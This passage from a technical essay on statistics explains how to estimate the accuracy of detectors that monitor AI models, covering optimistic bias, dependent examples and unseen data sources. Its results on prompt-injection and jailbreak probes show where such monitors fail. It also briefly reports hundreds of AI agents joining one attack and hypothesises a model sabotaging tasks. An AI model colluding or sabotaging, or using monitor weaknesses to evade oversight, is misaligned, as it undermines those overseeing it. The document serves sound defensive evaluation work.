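| One nearest neighbour, random labels | 0% | 50% | 31.6% | 50.0% |
| Probe that fits its training data perfectly | 0% | 20% | 12.6% | 14.8% |
| Probe with a strong penalty | 8% | 14% | 11.8% | 12.0% |

The .632+ estimate for the perfectly fitting probe looks too low. The probe got 20% of unseen transcripts wrong after training on 63% of the data, and .632+ puts the error of the final probe, trained on all the data, at 14.8%. For that to be right, the remaining data would have to remove a quarter of the mistakes, which seems unlikely. In the simulations, .632+ also underestimated the error. With 14 examples and a real difference between the classes, the nearest-neighbour rule had a true error of 29.3%. Leave-one-out cross-validation estimated 28.7% on average and .632+ estimated 25.7%.

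On random labels, where the true error rate is 50%, the .632+ estimate averaged 41.3% with 14 examples and 43.9% with 20. Efron and Tibshirani cap E₁, the leave-one-out bootstrap error, at γ, the error rate expected if labels and inputs were unrelated. The cap lowers estimates that are too high by chance but doesn't raise those that are too low, so the average falls. Random labels also rarely split evenly, which pulls γ itself slightly below 50%.

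They still recommend .632+, because it varies less from one training set to the next. Across 24 experiments, its root-mean-square error was a median of 78% of that of leave-one-out cross-validation. Comparing it only with leave-one-out somewhat overstates the bootstrap's advantage. Five-fold cross-validation repeated over ten random splits takes 50 training runs, the same number as the bootstrap, and in the 14-example problem its root-mean-square error was 13.3 points, against 12.0 for .632+ and 15.1 for leave-one-out. For a probe that separates its training data perfectly, repeated cross-validation looks like the safer choice, because .632+ averages in the error on the training data, which is zero for such a probe.

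A separate problem is that a useless detector can look accurate when dangerous transcripts are rare. If 2% of transcripts are dangerous and the detector flags 2%, γ is only 3.9%, so a useless detector would be 96% accurate. A developer would learn more by estimating the miss rate alone. Its no-information value is 1 − q, the share of transcripts that the detector lets through.

Like cross-validation, the bootstrap gives little information about the accuracy of the particular detector being evaluated. Bates and colleagues extend their least-squares result to the bootstrap, showing that its estimate is also closer to the average accuracy of detectors trained on different samples than to the accuracy of the fitted detector.

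### Choosing the best of many detectors

Developers rarely train just one detector. A probe can read any layer of the model, and developers must also choose the penalty strength, the threshold and the random seed, a number that fixes the random parts of training. Thirty layers, five penalty strengths and four seeds make 600 probes. Kramár and colleagues chose among 100 seeds for their Gemini probes.

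Suppose 100 detectors each have a true error of exactly 10%, and the developer tests each on 500 examples and picks the one with the lowest measured error. The standard error of each measurement is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500), or 1.34 percentage points. The lowest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations below the mean, so the chosen detector will have a measured error of about 10 − 2.51 × 1.34, or 6.6% (6.8% by the exact binomial calculation). This is about a third lower than its true error, even though the detector is no better than the other 99.

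The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates. The best of ten would have a measured miss rate of about 7.9%, and the best of 1,000 about 5.7%. Real detectors tend to make mistakes on the same examples, which reduces the excess. If the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 100 would have a measured miss rate of about 7.6%. Using a small test set increases the excess much more than adding candidates does. With 50 dangerous transcripts and a true miss rate of 10%, there is a 40% chance that at least one of 100 independent detectors misses none of them.

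Choosing a threshold on the same data used to measure accuracy also inflates the result. Suppose a developer takes 100 harmless transcripts and picks the lowest threshold that flags only one. The measured false-alarm rate is 1%, but the threshold sits just above the second-highest score, and on average 2 in 101 new harmless transcripts will exceed that score. The expected false-alarm rate is therefore about 2%, double the measured rate. With 1,000 transcripts and ten flags, the measured rate is still 1%, but the expected rate is only 1.1%.

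Cross-validation overstates accuracy if the developer uses it to choose the settings and then reports the best result. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed this on simulated gene-expression datasets with 40 samples and 6,000 features. The features were all noise, so the true error was 50%. When they tuned one setting of a classifier by ten-fold cross-validation, the lowest error averaged 37.8% and was below 30% on 18.5% of the datasets. For a support vector machine with two tuned settings, the average was 41.7%.

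### Nested cross-validation

Their remedy is to treat the search for good settings as part of the training, and to keep the test examples out of all of it:

1. Deal the data into outer folds and set one aside.
2. On the remaining data, run ordinary cross-validation for every combination of settings, and pick the combination with the lowest error.
3. Train a detector with those settings on all the remaining data, and test it on the fold set aside.
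4. Repeat for every outer fold and average the test errors.
5. For the detector that goes into use, run the search of step 2 on all the data and train with the winning settings.

Nested cross-validation estimates the accuracy of the whole training procedure, including the search for the best settings. One outer fold may pick layer 12 and another layer 19, which is acceptable because the final choice of layer is subject to the same instability. With 600 combinations of settings, ten outer folds and five inner folds, the procedure takes about 30,000 training runs. That is feasible for probes on stored activations, but not for most fine-tuned language models.

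On data with ten informative features out of 6,000, nested cross-validation estimated an error of 35.3%, while the true error was 32.0%. On pure noise it estimated 54.2%. Varma and Simon attribute both overestimates to training on 39 samples rather than 40, but this can't explain the noise result, because the true error on noise is 50% for any number of samples. A more likely cause is that they left out one sample at a time from two classes of 20. The training set then always has one sample fewer from the held-out sample's class, which biases the classifier towards the other class. Larger, stratified outer folds would mostly avoid this.

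Any step that uses the labels has to go inside the cross-validation loop. Varma and Simon recount earlier work in which researchers picked the most informative genes using all the data and cross-validated only the fitting. The estimated error was near zero even when the classes did not differ. Using every transcript to pick a probe's layer, or the most informative activation values, would be the same mistake. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the layer has to be chosen without the left-out dataset.

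Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, compared the two ways of cross-validating on 13 benchmark datasets, most with a few hundred training examples. They tuned only two settings, yet tuning once on all the data made the error look lower on every dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. On the thyroid data, it gave an error of 3.7% instead of 4.3%, an understatement of one eighth.

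That is far less than the 12 points on pure noise. The candidates in the benchmarks differed in real quality, so the search was not choosing on luck alone, and there were more examples per candidate. For a probe developer with 50 dangerous examples and 600 combinations, the inflation is probably somewhere between the two figures. This is a guess, but a nested run would measure the inflation for any given dataset.

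The bias from a shortcut does not cancel out when developers compare methods, even if they use the shortcut for every method. In another experiment, Cawley and Talbot fixed each method's settings using the median of five tuning runs, whose data overlapped with the later test sets. On the heart-disease data, two methods each had an error of 16.7% without this shortcut. With it, the error fell to 15.7% for the method with the noisier search for settings, but only to 16.4% for the other.

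Too much searching can also make the detector itself worse. Cawley and Talbot tuned one setting per feature, step by step, on 1,000 simulated datasets of 64 examples each. The cross-validated error kept falling, but the true error fell for only about 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise. Nested cross-validation would measure this increase in error but not prevent it.

Bernau, Augustin and Boulesteix propose a correction that takes less computation than nested cross-validation. They use a weighted mean of the errors at the different settings, which keeps the result between the lowest and highest of those errors. Nested cross-validation does not guarantee this.

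### Going back to the same test set

Nested cross-validation requires a program that can repeat every choice in every fold, but much of the work on a detector depends on a person's judgement. A developer looks at the test results, notices that the detector misses a certain kind of sabotage, adds training examples and tests again. The new detector now depends on the test set, and no program can repeat the developer's reasoning for each fold. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) points to competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants test repeatedly on one dataset and the organisers then score them once on another. Comparing the two sets of scores often reveals significant overfitting to the reused dataset.

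*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a simple example in which reusing a test set of 10,000 examples inflates measured accuracy. The training and test sets each contain 10,000 examples with 10,000 features, and the labels are unrelated to any feature. An imaginary analyst keeps a feature if its correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and is at least 0.01 in size in each. The final classifier adds up the 500 best features, each multiplied by the sign of its correlation. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets but 50% on fresh data.

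The figure of 63% follows from a short calculation. Chance correlations have a standard deviation of 0.01 here, so about 500 of the 10,000 features pass both checks. Those that pass have an average correlation of about 0.015 in the test set. Each check against the test set reveals very little, but the classifier adds up all 500 features, and their total has a mean of 7.6 in the direction of the right answer and a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4. A normal variable with that mean and standard deviation has the right sign 63% of the time.

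Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout called Thresholdout, an algorithm that limits what the developer learns about the test set. When the developer submits a detector, the algorithm compares its error on the training data with its error on the test data. If the two differ by less than a threshold, which has random noise added, the developer sees only the training error. Otherwise the developer sees the test error, also with noise. The developer therefore learns about the test set only when a detector has overfitted, and each time this happens it uses up part of a fixed budget. For n independent test examples, the number of queries can grow exponentially with n, provided that the number of overfitted detectors grows more slowly than n².

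In the noise experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. Its threshold was 0.04, so a reported accuracy could be off by about that much, and the proof requires an even higher threshold. An error of four points may be tolerable for overall accuracy, but it is far too large for checking a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) adds that the budget would quickly run out if many of the ideas under test are bad. A probe that fits its training data perfectly overfits nearly every time, so it would use up the budget fast. For most developers, the practical alternative is the cruder method of keeping a second test set and using it only once.

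### What the corrections leave untouched

For almost a decade, thousands of researchers tuned their image classifiers on the same two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. To check how much this reuse had inflated measured accuracy, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, collected a new test set as close to the original CIFAR-10 one as they could. Accuracy dropped by 4 to 10 points for a broad range of deep-learning models, but they judged reuse of the original test set an unlikely cause.

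The larger follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by the same four researchers, split the rise in error into parts. Write S for the old test set, D for the population behind it, and S′ and D′ for the new ones. With L for the error on each,

L(S′) − L(S) = [L(D) − L(S)] + [L(D′) − L(D)] + [L(S′) − L(D′)].

The adaptivity gap, L(D) − L(S), is the excess from tuning on the old test set. The distribution gap, L(D′) − L(D), comes from differences between the populations. The remainder, L(S′) − L(D′), is sampling error in the new test. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, this error was at most about one percentage point.

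On ImageNet, accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new test set than on the old one, and the best model on the old set fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones, even though they came after more rounds of tuning on the same images. If tuning had caused the drop, they should have lost the most. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much simpler method from before neural networks became dominant fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking of the models also hardly changed.

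Recht and colleagues conclude that most of the drop came from a distribution gap. They had copied the original sources, instructions and labelling process, but small differences in how people selected the images made the new ones slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels.

This is mildly reassuring about reuse, but it transfers poorly to detectors of dangerous behaviour. The old ImageNet test set had more than 10,000 images. On 10,000 images, the best of 1,000 equally accurate, independent models with a 20% error rate would look only about 1.3 points too good. The excess would be much larger on a test set with 60 dangerous transcripts.

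The bootstrap, nested cross-validation and the reusable holdout all address the difference between L(S) and L(D) using data from D. Even a flawless correction therefore gives an error rate for the old population and leaves the distribution gap unmeasured. For example, nested cross-validation on short prompts would not have revealed that Kramár and colleagues' attention probe missed most attacks in very long ones. These methods also treat the examples as independent. If ten transcripts come from one task, a resample that leaves one out will almost always contain some of the others, so the one left out is hardly new.

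## What goes wrong when the examples are not independent?

Cross-validation, the bootstrap and the usual confidence intervals all assume that the labelled examples are independent, but examples of AI behaviour rarely are. Getting a model to misbehave on purpose takes a lot of work, so researchers who have built one scenario that succeeds usually run it many times.

### Where related examples come from

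The most common source of dependence is a shared template. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that the prompts in safety tests come from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families, so responses within a family resemble each other. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutors that give in to a student's mistakes, has 3,240 examples, but these are nine variants each of 360 scenario families.

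Answers to the same question are also related. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compares classifiers that judge whether a model's answer to a hostile question is harmful. Sixteen models answered every question, so the same question can appear 16 times, or more when the attack technique varies. Datasets on deception often pair an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question. Developers cut long agent runs into windows short enough for a detector to read, and all the windows from one run share a task and a model. In live traffic, one user may account for hundreds of sessions.

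Public datasets overlap as well. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which tests detectors of malicious prompts, found that 10.5% of its prompts were exact duplicates across datasets. AI agents can act together, too. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined one attack, based on an August investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. Such an attack gives a developer hundreds of positive examples but only one event.

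Related examples on both sides of the train-test split make measured accuracy too high, and related examples within the test set make the confidence interval too narrow. A developer who keeps each scenario on one side of the split avoids the inflated accuracy but still has to widen the interval to account for related examples in the test set.

### Related examples on both sides of a split

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain the inflation with an imaginary test for Parkinson's disease based on walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease in this group, and Saeb and colleagues put the accuracy on a new person at roughly 50%. If each person contributes ten records and all 40 are shuffled into folds, nearly every test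 record has other records of the same person in the training set, at exactly the same speed. Accuracy is then 100%, because the classifier can easily identify the person from their speed and doesn't have to identify the disease.

A detector can take the same shortcut. Suppose a model sabotages almost every run of a database task and no run of a web-design task. A detector that only recognises databases will do very well on held-out runs of both tasks but will be useless on a third task.

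The shortcut helps only if the scenario predicts the label. In paired data, each question has one honest and one deceptive answer, so recognising the question doesn't help and can even hurt. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier that matched each test answer to its partner in the training set would get every answer wrong. Random splits can therefore understate accuracy on paired data, although in most of the measurements below they overstate it.

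### Grouped cross-validation

Grouped cross-validation keeps related examples together:

1. Label each example with its group, such as the scenario, question or user it came from.
2. Merge groups that contain near-duplicate texts.
3. Deal whole groups into folds, keeping the share of dangerous examples as even as the groups allow.
4. Train and test as in ordinary cross-validation.
5. If an inner loop chooses the layer, penalty or threshold, group its folds in the same way. Otherwise the search will favour settings that help the detector recognise scenarios.

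Step 2 needs a definition of a near-duplicate. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, a vendor's own paper about its detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), cut each prompt into all its runs of five consecutive characters. The similarity of two prompts is then

J = (runs that occur in both) / (distinct runs that occur in either),

known as the Jaccard similarity. They group prompts with J of about 0.8 or more. If prompt A resembles B and B resembles C, all three go into one group, even if A and C have little in common.

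The collection has 12,111 prompts, which make about 73 million pairs. MinHash makes each comparison shorter. It assigns every distinct run of characters a random number and keeps only the smallest number for each prompt. The smallest number across two prompts is equally likely to belong to any of their distinct runs, and the two prompts have the same minimum exactly when that run occurs in both. The probability of a match is therefore J. Repeating this with many random assignments gives each prompt a short list of numbers, and the fraction of positions where two lists match is an estimate of J. Locality-sensitive hashing then finds prompts with similar lists without going through every pair.

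Character overlap misses paraphrases. A prompt of 200 characters has 196 five-character runs. Replacing one eight-letter word with another changes 12 of them, so replacing two such words leaves 172 shared runs out of 220 distinct ones. J then falls to 0.78, which is low enough to put the edited copy in a different group from the original. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that their check would miss prompts that are heavily paraphrased or translated, and they plan to add measures of similarity in meaning.

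It is more reliable to record each prompt's family when the prompt is written. *Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of safety filters for image generators, kept every prompt and its five dialect paraphrases on the same side of the split. A check for overlap between the two sides then found a maximum J of 0.68, for a single pair.

### How large the inflation has been

Saeb and colleagues measured the effect on phone-sensor recordings of 30 people performing six activities, with about 343 records per person. When they shuffled the records into folds, the error was about 2% however many people they included. Keeping each person's records in the same fold raised the error to 27% with two people and two folds, 9% with 30 people and two folds, and about 7% with 30 people and 30 folds. Even the lowest of these errors was more than three times the error with shuffled records.

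The fall from 27% to 7% shows that grouped estimates depend heavily on the number of groups in training. When there were only two people, each classifier was trained on just one of them. Saeb and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they could check both methods against new subjects. The grouped estimate was closer to the true error, and the gap between the methods narrowed as the number of subjects grew.

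They also reviewed 62 published studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones and wearable sensors. In 28 of them, records from the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. Among the studies that reported accuracy, the median error was 5.6% when this could happen and 13.0% when each person's records were kept in one set. The studies addressed different problems, so the way they split the data may not account for the whole difference.

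Ecologists have the same problem with observations from neighbouring places or from a single animal. In *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) simulated 100 landscapes, fitted models to each, and tested them on the other 99 to find their true error. Random splits gave error estimates that were much too low. Splitting the map into blocks gave estimates much closer to the truth, as long as the blocks were substantially wider than the distance over which the model's errors resembled each other. In real tracking data from 43 elk, a model of where the animals go looked outstanding when tested with random folds. Folds that kept each elk's positions together gave lower scores that varied far more from fold to fold. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for Species Distribution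 Modeling* (2025) found that random splits overstated AUROC by up to 0.16.

The inflation also depends on the classifier. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) studied programs that sort purchases into categories by their descriptions. It found that allowing identical descriptions in both the training and test sets raised accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 percentage points for classifiers that learn from the words. On one dataset, a nearest-neighbour classifier gained 8.6 points and a fine-tuned language model only 3.4. A nearest-neighbour classifier can look up the duplicate, so it has the most to gain. Subtracting a standard amount for leakage therefore won't reliably correct a published accuracy figure.

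Measurements on safety classifiers are scarce. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five language models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, and trained probes to tell the versions apart by their activations. Keeping all examples from the same question in one fold lowered AUROC by less than 0.007 for most models and by 0.0192 at most. These drops are small, but the data contain both a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, so a probe gains little from recognising the question. AUROC was also above 0.9997 for four of the five models, which left little inflation to detect.

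Grouping by question could not reveal a more serious problem with these probes. All the honest examples came from one version of a model and all the dishonest ones from the other. In a control experiment, Zolfaghari found that fine-tuning on any data leaves a trace in the activations, and that a probe can reach an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from this trace alone. Further analysis suggested that the honesty signal is largely, though not entirely, distinct from the trace. But AUROC fell almost to chance when Zolfaghari reworded the questions. A small gap between random and grouped folds is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work elsewhere.

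Goehausen and Sousa test detectors of malicious prompts with both random and grouped folds to measure the gap in results, but their text doesn't report its size. Their headline result, 95.4% of attacks caught at a false-alarm rate of 1.0%, comes from the random folds, so it includes any inflation that random folds cause. The duplicates that *When Benchmarks Lie* found were all harmless prompts, so leakage through them would mainly make the false-alarm rate look too low and leave the detection rate roughly unchanged.

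### How many independent examples a test set is worth

Grouping the folds corrects the estimate but not its confidence interval. Suppose the test set has n transcripts, m from each scenario. Each error has variance σ², and any two errors within a scenario have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is nσ², plus ρσ² for each of the n(m − 1) ordered pairs within a scenario. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

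(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The term in square brackets is the design effect, and n divided by the design effect is the effective sample size. For 2,000 transcripts from 50 scenarios, m is 40. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.3 = 12.7, so the 2,000 transcripts are as informative as about 157 independent ones. If all the transcripts are dangerous and the detector catches 90% of them, the usual 95% interval is 88.7% to 91.3%, and the corrected interval is 85.3% to 94.7%.

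Running the same scenarios more often barely helps. Collecting ten times as many transcripts from the 50 scenarios raises the effective sample size from 157 to 166, and it can never exceed 50/0.3, or 167. Spreading the original 2,000 transcripts over 100 scenarios would raise the effective sample size to 299.

This ceiling matters most for false alarms. Harmless transcripts from 50 scenarios are equivalent to at most 167 independent examples, however many transcripts there are. If a detector raised no alarm on any of them, the test would show with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate is below about 1.8%. Showing that it is below 0.1%, as in the earlier example, would take 2,995 independent examples. The 1.8% figure is rough because it comes from putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes as a first-order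 heuristic. The correlation between false alarms may also differ from the correlation between misses, so developers should estimate ρ separately for harmless and dangerous transcripts.

A correlation of 0.3 is not extreme. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. Counting every row of data separately would have made one of its effective sample sizes more than 100 times too large.

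Unequal group sizes reduce the effective sample size further. The design effect then uses the sum of the squared group sizes divided by n in place of m. Suppose one scenario supplies 1,020 of the 2,000 transcripts and the other 49 supply 20 each. The value replacing m is 530, the design effect is about 160, and the effective sample size is 13. A developer whose positive examples come mostly from one large incident has this problem. Computing the error for each scenario and then averaging over scenarios would bring the effective sample size back to about 150, but this measures the error on a typical scenario, which may differ from the error on a typical transcript.

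Reports don't always make the unit clear. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a safety result for Anthropic's Claude 2 in which four of 328 prompts led to a harmful answer. Anthropic had sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, and one of the four prompts produced a harmful answer in about half its attempts. Readers can't calculate the share of answers that were harmful, which is what users experience, from the number of prompts alone.

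### Intervals from whole groups

A developer does not need to know ρ to get a valid interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for tests of language models that contain related questions. With eᵢ for the error on transcript i and ē for the average error, the usual form is

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c [ Σ_{i in c} (eᵢ − ē) ]² ),

where c runs over the scenarios. Adding up the deviations within a scenario before squaring them is what captures the dependence. If the errors in a scenario are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they are identical, each scenario counts as one observation.

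The cluster bootstrap does the same job for measures such as AUROC or precision that are not simple averages:

1. Train the detector and score the test set once.
2. Draw scenarios at random with replacement, as many as the test set contains.
3. Take all the transcripts of each drawn scenario, twice if the scenario came up twice, and compute the measure on them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

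This bootstrap never retrains the detector, unlike the one that corrects for optimism. Its interval therefore accounts for chance in which scenarios ended up in the test set, but not in the training set.

Both methods need a fair number of groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites econometric advice that clustered standard errors are too small with fewer than about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to give a false positive 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated classifiers on texts from a limited number of authors. Formula-based intervals were accurate only when adjusted for both the effective sample size and the degrees of freedom. With ten scenarios, the degrees-of-freedom adjustment would raise the multiplier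 for a 95% interval from 1.96 to 2.26.

Anglin also tested a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws authors and then draws texts by each author. It was more accurate than the cluster bootstrap when authors had written a moderate number of texts, but its intervals were too wide when they had written only a few.

Neither bootstrap gives a useful interval when the detector has a perfect score. If a detector catches every dangerous transcript in the test set, it also catches every one in every resample, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. Anglin's remedy for independent texts is to add one or two invented successes and the same number of invented failures before resampling. For grouped data, the invented cases would presumably have to be whole scenarios.

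Dependence is less of a problem when developers compare two detectors on the same scenarios, because a hard scenario lowers both scores. *Who Gets Named* makes this point about comparing language models on a shared set of prompts, where correcting for clustering between prompts would make the interval too wide. Developers can compute the difference in scores for each scenario and treat those differences as the data.

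### Choosing the groups

The groups should match whatever will be new in deployment. Saeb and colleagues contrast diagnosis, where a classifier meets new patients and the folds must separate people, with prognosis, where it follows known patients and the folds should separate earlier records from later ones. Roberts and colleagues likewise accept random folds for a model that will only make predictions about the individuals in its training data. For detectors, the choice looks like this:

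| New in deployment | Keep together in one fold |
|---|---|
| More runs of the tasks in the training data | All windows from one run |
| New tasks | All runs of one task, honest and dangerous |
| New users | All sessions by one user |
| New attack techniques | All prompts that use one technique |
| New incidents | All transcripts from one incident |

A new deployment will often involve several new things at once. *Do Encoders Suffice?* groups its folds by question, which leaves the same 16 models on both sides of the split. Its estimate therefore applies to new questions answered by models that were already in the training data. To estimate accuracy on new questions and new models together, a developer would have to remove from training every example that shares a question or a model with the test fold, which quickly shrinks the training set.

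Little, who reviewed the Saeb study, criticises this rule in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). He argues that if each person's records have their own distribution, leaving a person out means testing on a different distribution from the one in training, so the classifier will do worse than it should. He proposes a model in which records are clustered by person but still independent, and random folds are valid. But that model in effect assumes that future records come from the same people. For a detector, this would mean that deployment repeats the developer's own scenarios, which is rarely plausible.

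Little's argument about small numbers of groups is stronger. If only one scenario in the data involves money, leaving it out tests the detector on something it had no chance to learn. Roberts and colleagues similarly warn that blocks can force a model to extrapolate further than it will have to in use. When they made the folds in their elk data coarser, so that elk in different folds also had separate home ranges, the scores fell no further, and they concluded that individual animals were already independent. A developer could likewise group examples by run, then by task, then by family of tasks, and stop when accuracy levels off. If accuracy keeps falling, the cause may be remaining dependence or forced extrapolation, and the developer can't tell which from the scores alone.

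Little also suggests running both random and grouped folds and treating a large gap between their scores as a sign that the classifier recognises individuals. The developer should then remove the features that let it do so, because grouping measures the problem without fixing it. Some shortcuts produce no gap. In Little's example, every healthy person in a dataset is younger than every patient, so a classifier can succeed by detecting age, even on people it wasn't trained on. Similarly, if every dangerous transcript in a collection is longer than every harmless one, a classifier that detects only length will pass any grouped test on that collection, and only transcripts from elsewhere will reveal the shortcut.

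## How accurate is a detector on data from a source it has never seen?

A developer who has several datasets, collected by different people in different ways, can estimate a detector's accuracy on an unseen source by leaving one dataset out of training and testing the detector on it. This is grouped cross-validation with whole datasets as the groups, and it usually gives much lower accuracy than random folds do.

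### The leave-one-dataset-out test

The developer leaves out each dataset in turn, chooses any layer, penalty or threshold using only the others, and reports the result on each left-out dataset as well as the average.

Testing a detector on data from an unseen source is a method from domain generalisation, the study of classifiers that must work in settings absent from their training data. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets for this purpose, each divided into domains such as hospitals or wildlife cameras. In the tumour dataset, the training slides come from some hospitals and the test slides from another. Accuracy was substantially lower under the shifted test conditions in all ten datasets. However, Koh and colleagues chose these datasets because accuracy dropped, and they list five others where a shift caused no substantial drop.

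Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) state in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that averaging over left-out domains assumes the old and new domains are all drawn from one "meta-distribution" over domains. This is the familiar assumption of independent and identically distributed examples, applied to whole datasets. It is harder to believe for datasets because nobody draws them at random.

*Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (Leinonen, Wong and colleagues, 2024) tested the method directly on 103,438 heart recordings from five sources. It treated each source in turn as a new hospital, estimated accuracy from the other four, and compared the estimate with the accuracy on the fifth. Cross-validation with random folds overestimated AUROC, averaged over diagnoses, by 0.04 to 0.11 across four kinds of classifier. When whole sources were left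 out instead, the average error was between −0.03 and 0.004.

The estimate was still unreliable for any single hospital. Its typical error (root mean square) ranged from 0.03 to 0.14, although it was smaller than the error of random folds for every classifier. Five hospitals are too few to show that the average error is near zero. For one of the neural networks, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.137, so their mean has a standard error of about 0.06. Like k-fold cross-validation, the method should also slightly underestimate performance, and with only two or three sources, leaving one out of training could matter a lot.

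### Malicious prompts from 17 datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin applied the test to activation probes that detect malicious prompts. The data are 105,034 prompts from 18 public datasets, and 47% are malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless ones include office emails and ordinary questions to chatbots. Fomin merged two datasets that use the same password game, leaving 17 to set aside one at a time.

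The main probe is a logistic regression on 4,096 activation values from the last layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, taken at the end of the user's message. Its AUROC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation, 0.997 on separate test sets from the same sources, and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. This means a harmless prompt outscored a malicious one in 8.8% of pairs on the left-out datasets, compared with 0.4% in cross-validation.

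| Language model | AUROC, five-fold cross-validation | AUROC, left-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 points (one point is 0.01 AUROC), although the gap calculated from the rounded figures for the smallest model is 16.9. The four models score almost the same in cross-validation, so a developer who relied on it would have no reason to prefer Llama or Gemma to Qwen.

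Part of the gap may come from pooling scores. The AUROC on left-out datasets combines the scores of 17 different probes, so it often compares a malicious prompt scored by one probe with a harmless prompt scored by another. In five-fold cross-validation, the five probes train on nearly the same mixture of data, so their scores should be comparable. When whole datasets are left out of training, one probe may score everything higher than another does, which lowers the pooled AUROC even if each probe ranks its own prompts well. The best threshold for a left-out dataset varied from 0.01 to 0.73, so the scores do shift. These shifts would also hurt an operator who uses one threshold everywhere, but the pooled AUROC doesn't separate their effect from that of bad ranking.

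The separate results for Llama-3.1-8B, at a threshold of 0.5, are more informative than the average:

| Left-out dataset contains | The figure is | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Only malicious prompts | the detection rate | InjecAgent 98.9%, AdvBench 90.8%, Mosscap 79.4%, LLMail 71.4%, Yanismiraoui 55.8%, HarmBench 42.8% |
| Only harmless prompts | the share passed without an alarm | Dolly 99.6%, OpenOrca 98.0%, SoftAge 95.1%, 10k Prompts 92.4%, Enron 82.6% |
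| Both kinds | the share of right verdicts | SafeGuard 96.7%, WildJailbreak 78.6%, Qualifire 77.8%, Deepset 77.7%, Jayavibhav 69.1%, BIPIA 63.1% |

The three rows measure different things, so figures can't be compared across rows. Even within the last row, figures are only roughly comparable because the datasets contain different shares of malicious examples. BIPIA is 95% malicious, so a detector that flagged everything would score 95% on it, above the probe's 63.1%. The same detector would score only 50% on Jayavibhav, which is half malicious.

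Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy with and without training on the same source. On Jayavibhav, accuracy was 94.5% when the probe had trained on other prompts from the dataset and 69.1% when it had not. On Mosscap, the collection of password attacks, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4%. The drop was smaller on SafeGuard, from 97.9% to 96.7%. The two figures for each dataset come from different samples of its prompts, which may account for a little of the difference.

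Detection rates differed widely between similar attacks and between models. InjecAgent and BIPIA both consist of instructions planted in material that an assistant reads, but the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks and did badly on BIPIA's. The probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of InjecAgent's attacks.

These detection rates come with a false-alarm rate of 6.8% on the harmless datasets, which is far too high for most deployments. When Fomin raised the threshold to lower the false-alarm rate to 3.0%, the probe caught 60% of planted instructions and 56% of jailbreaks. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it caught about 20% of each. PromptGuard 2, a text classifier, caught 37% of planted instructions and 49% of jailbreaks at that same rate.

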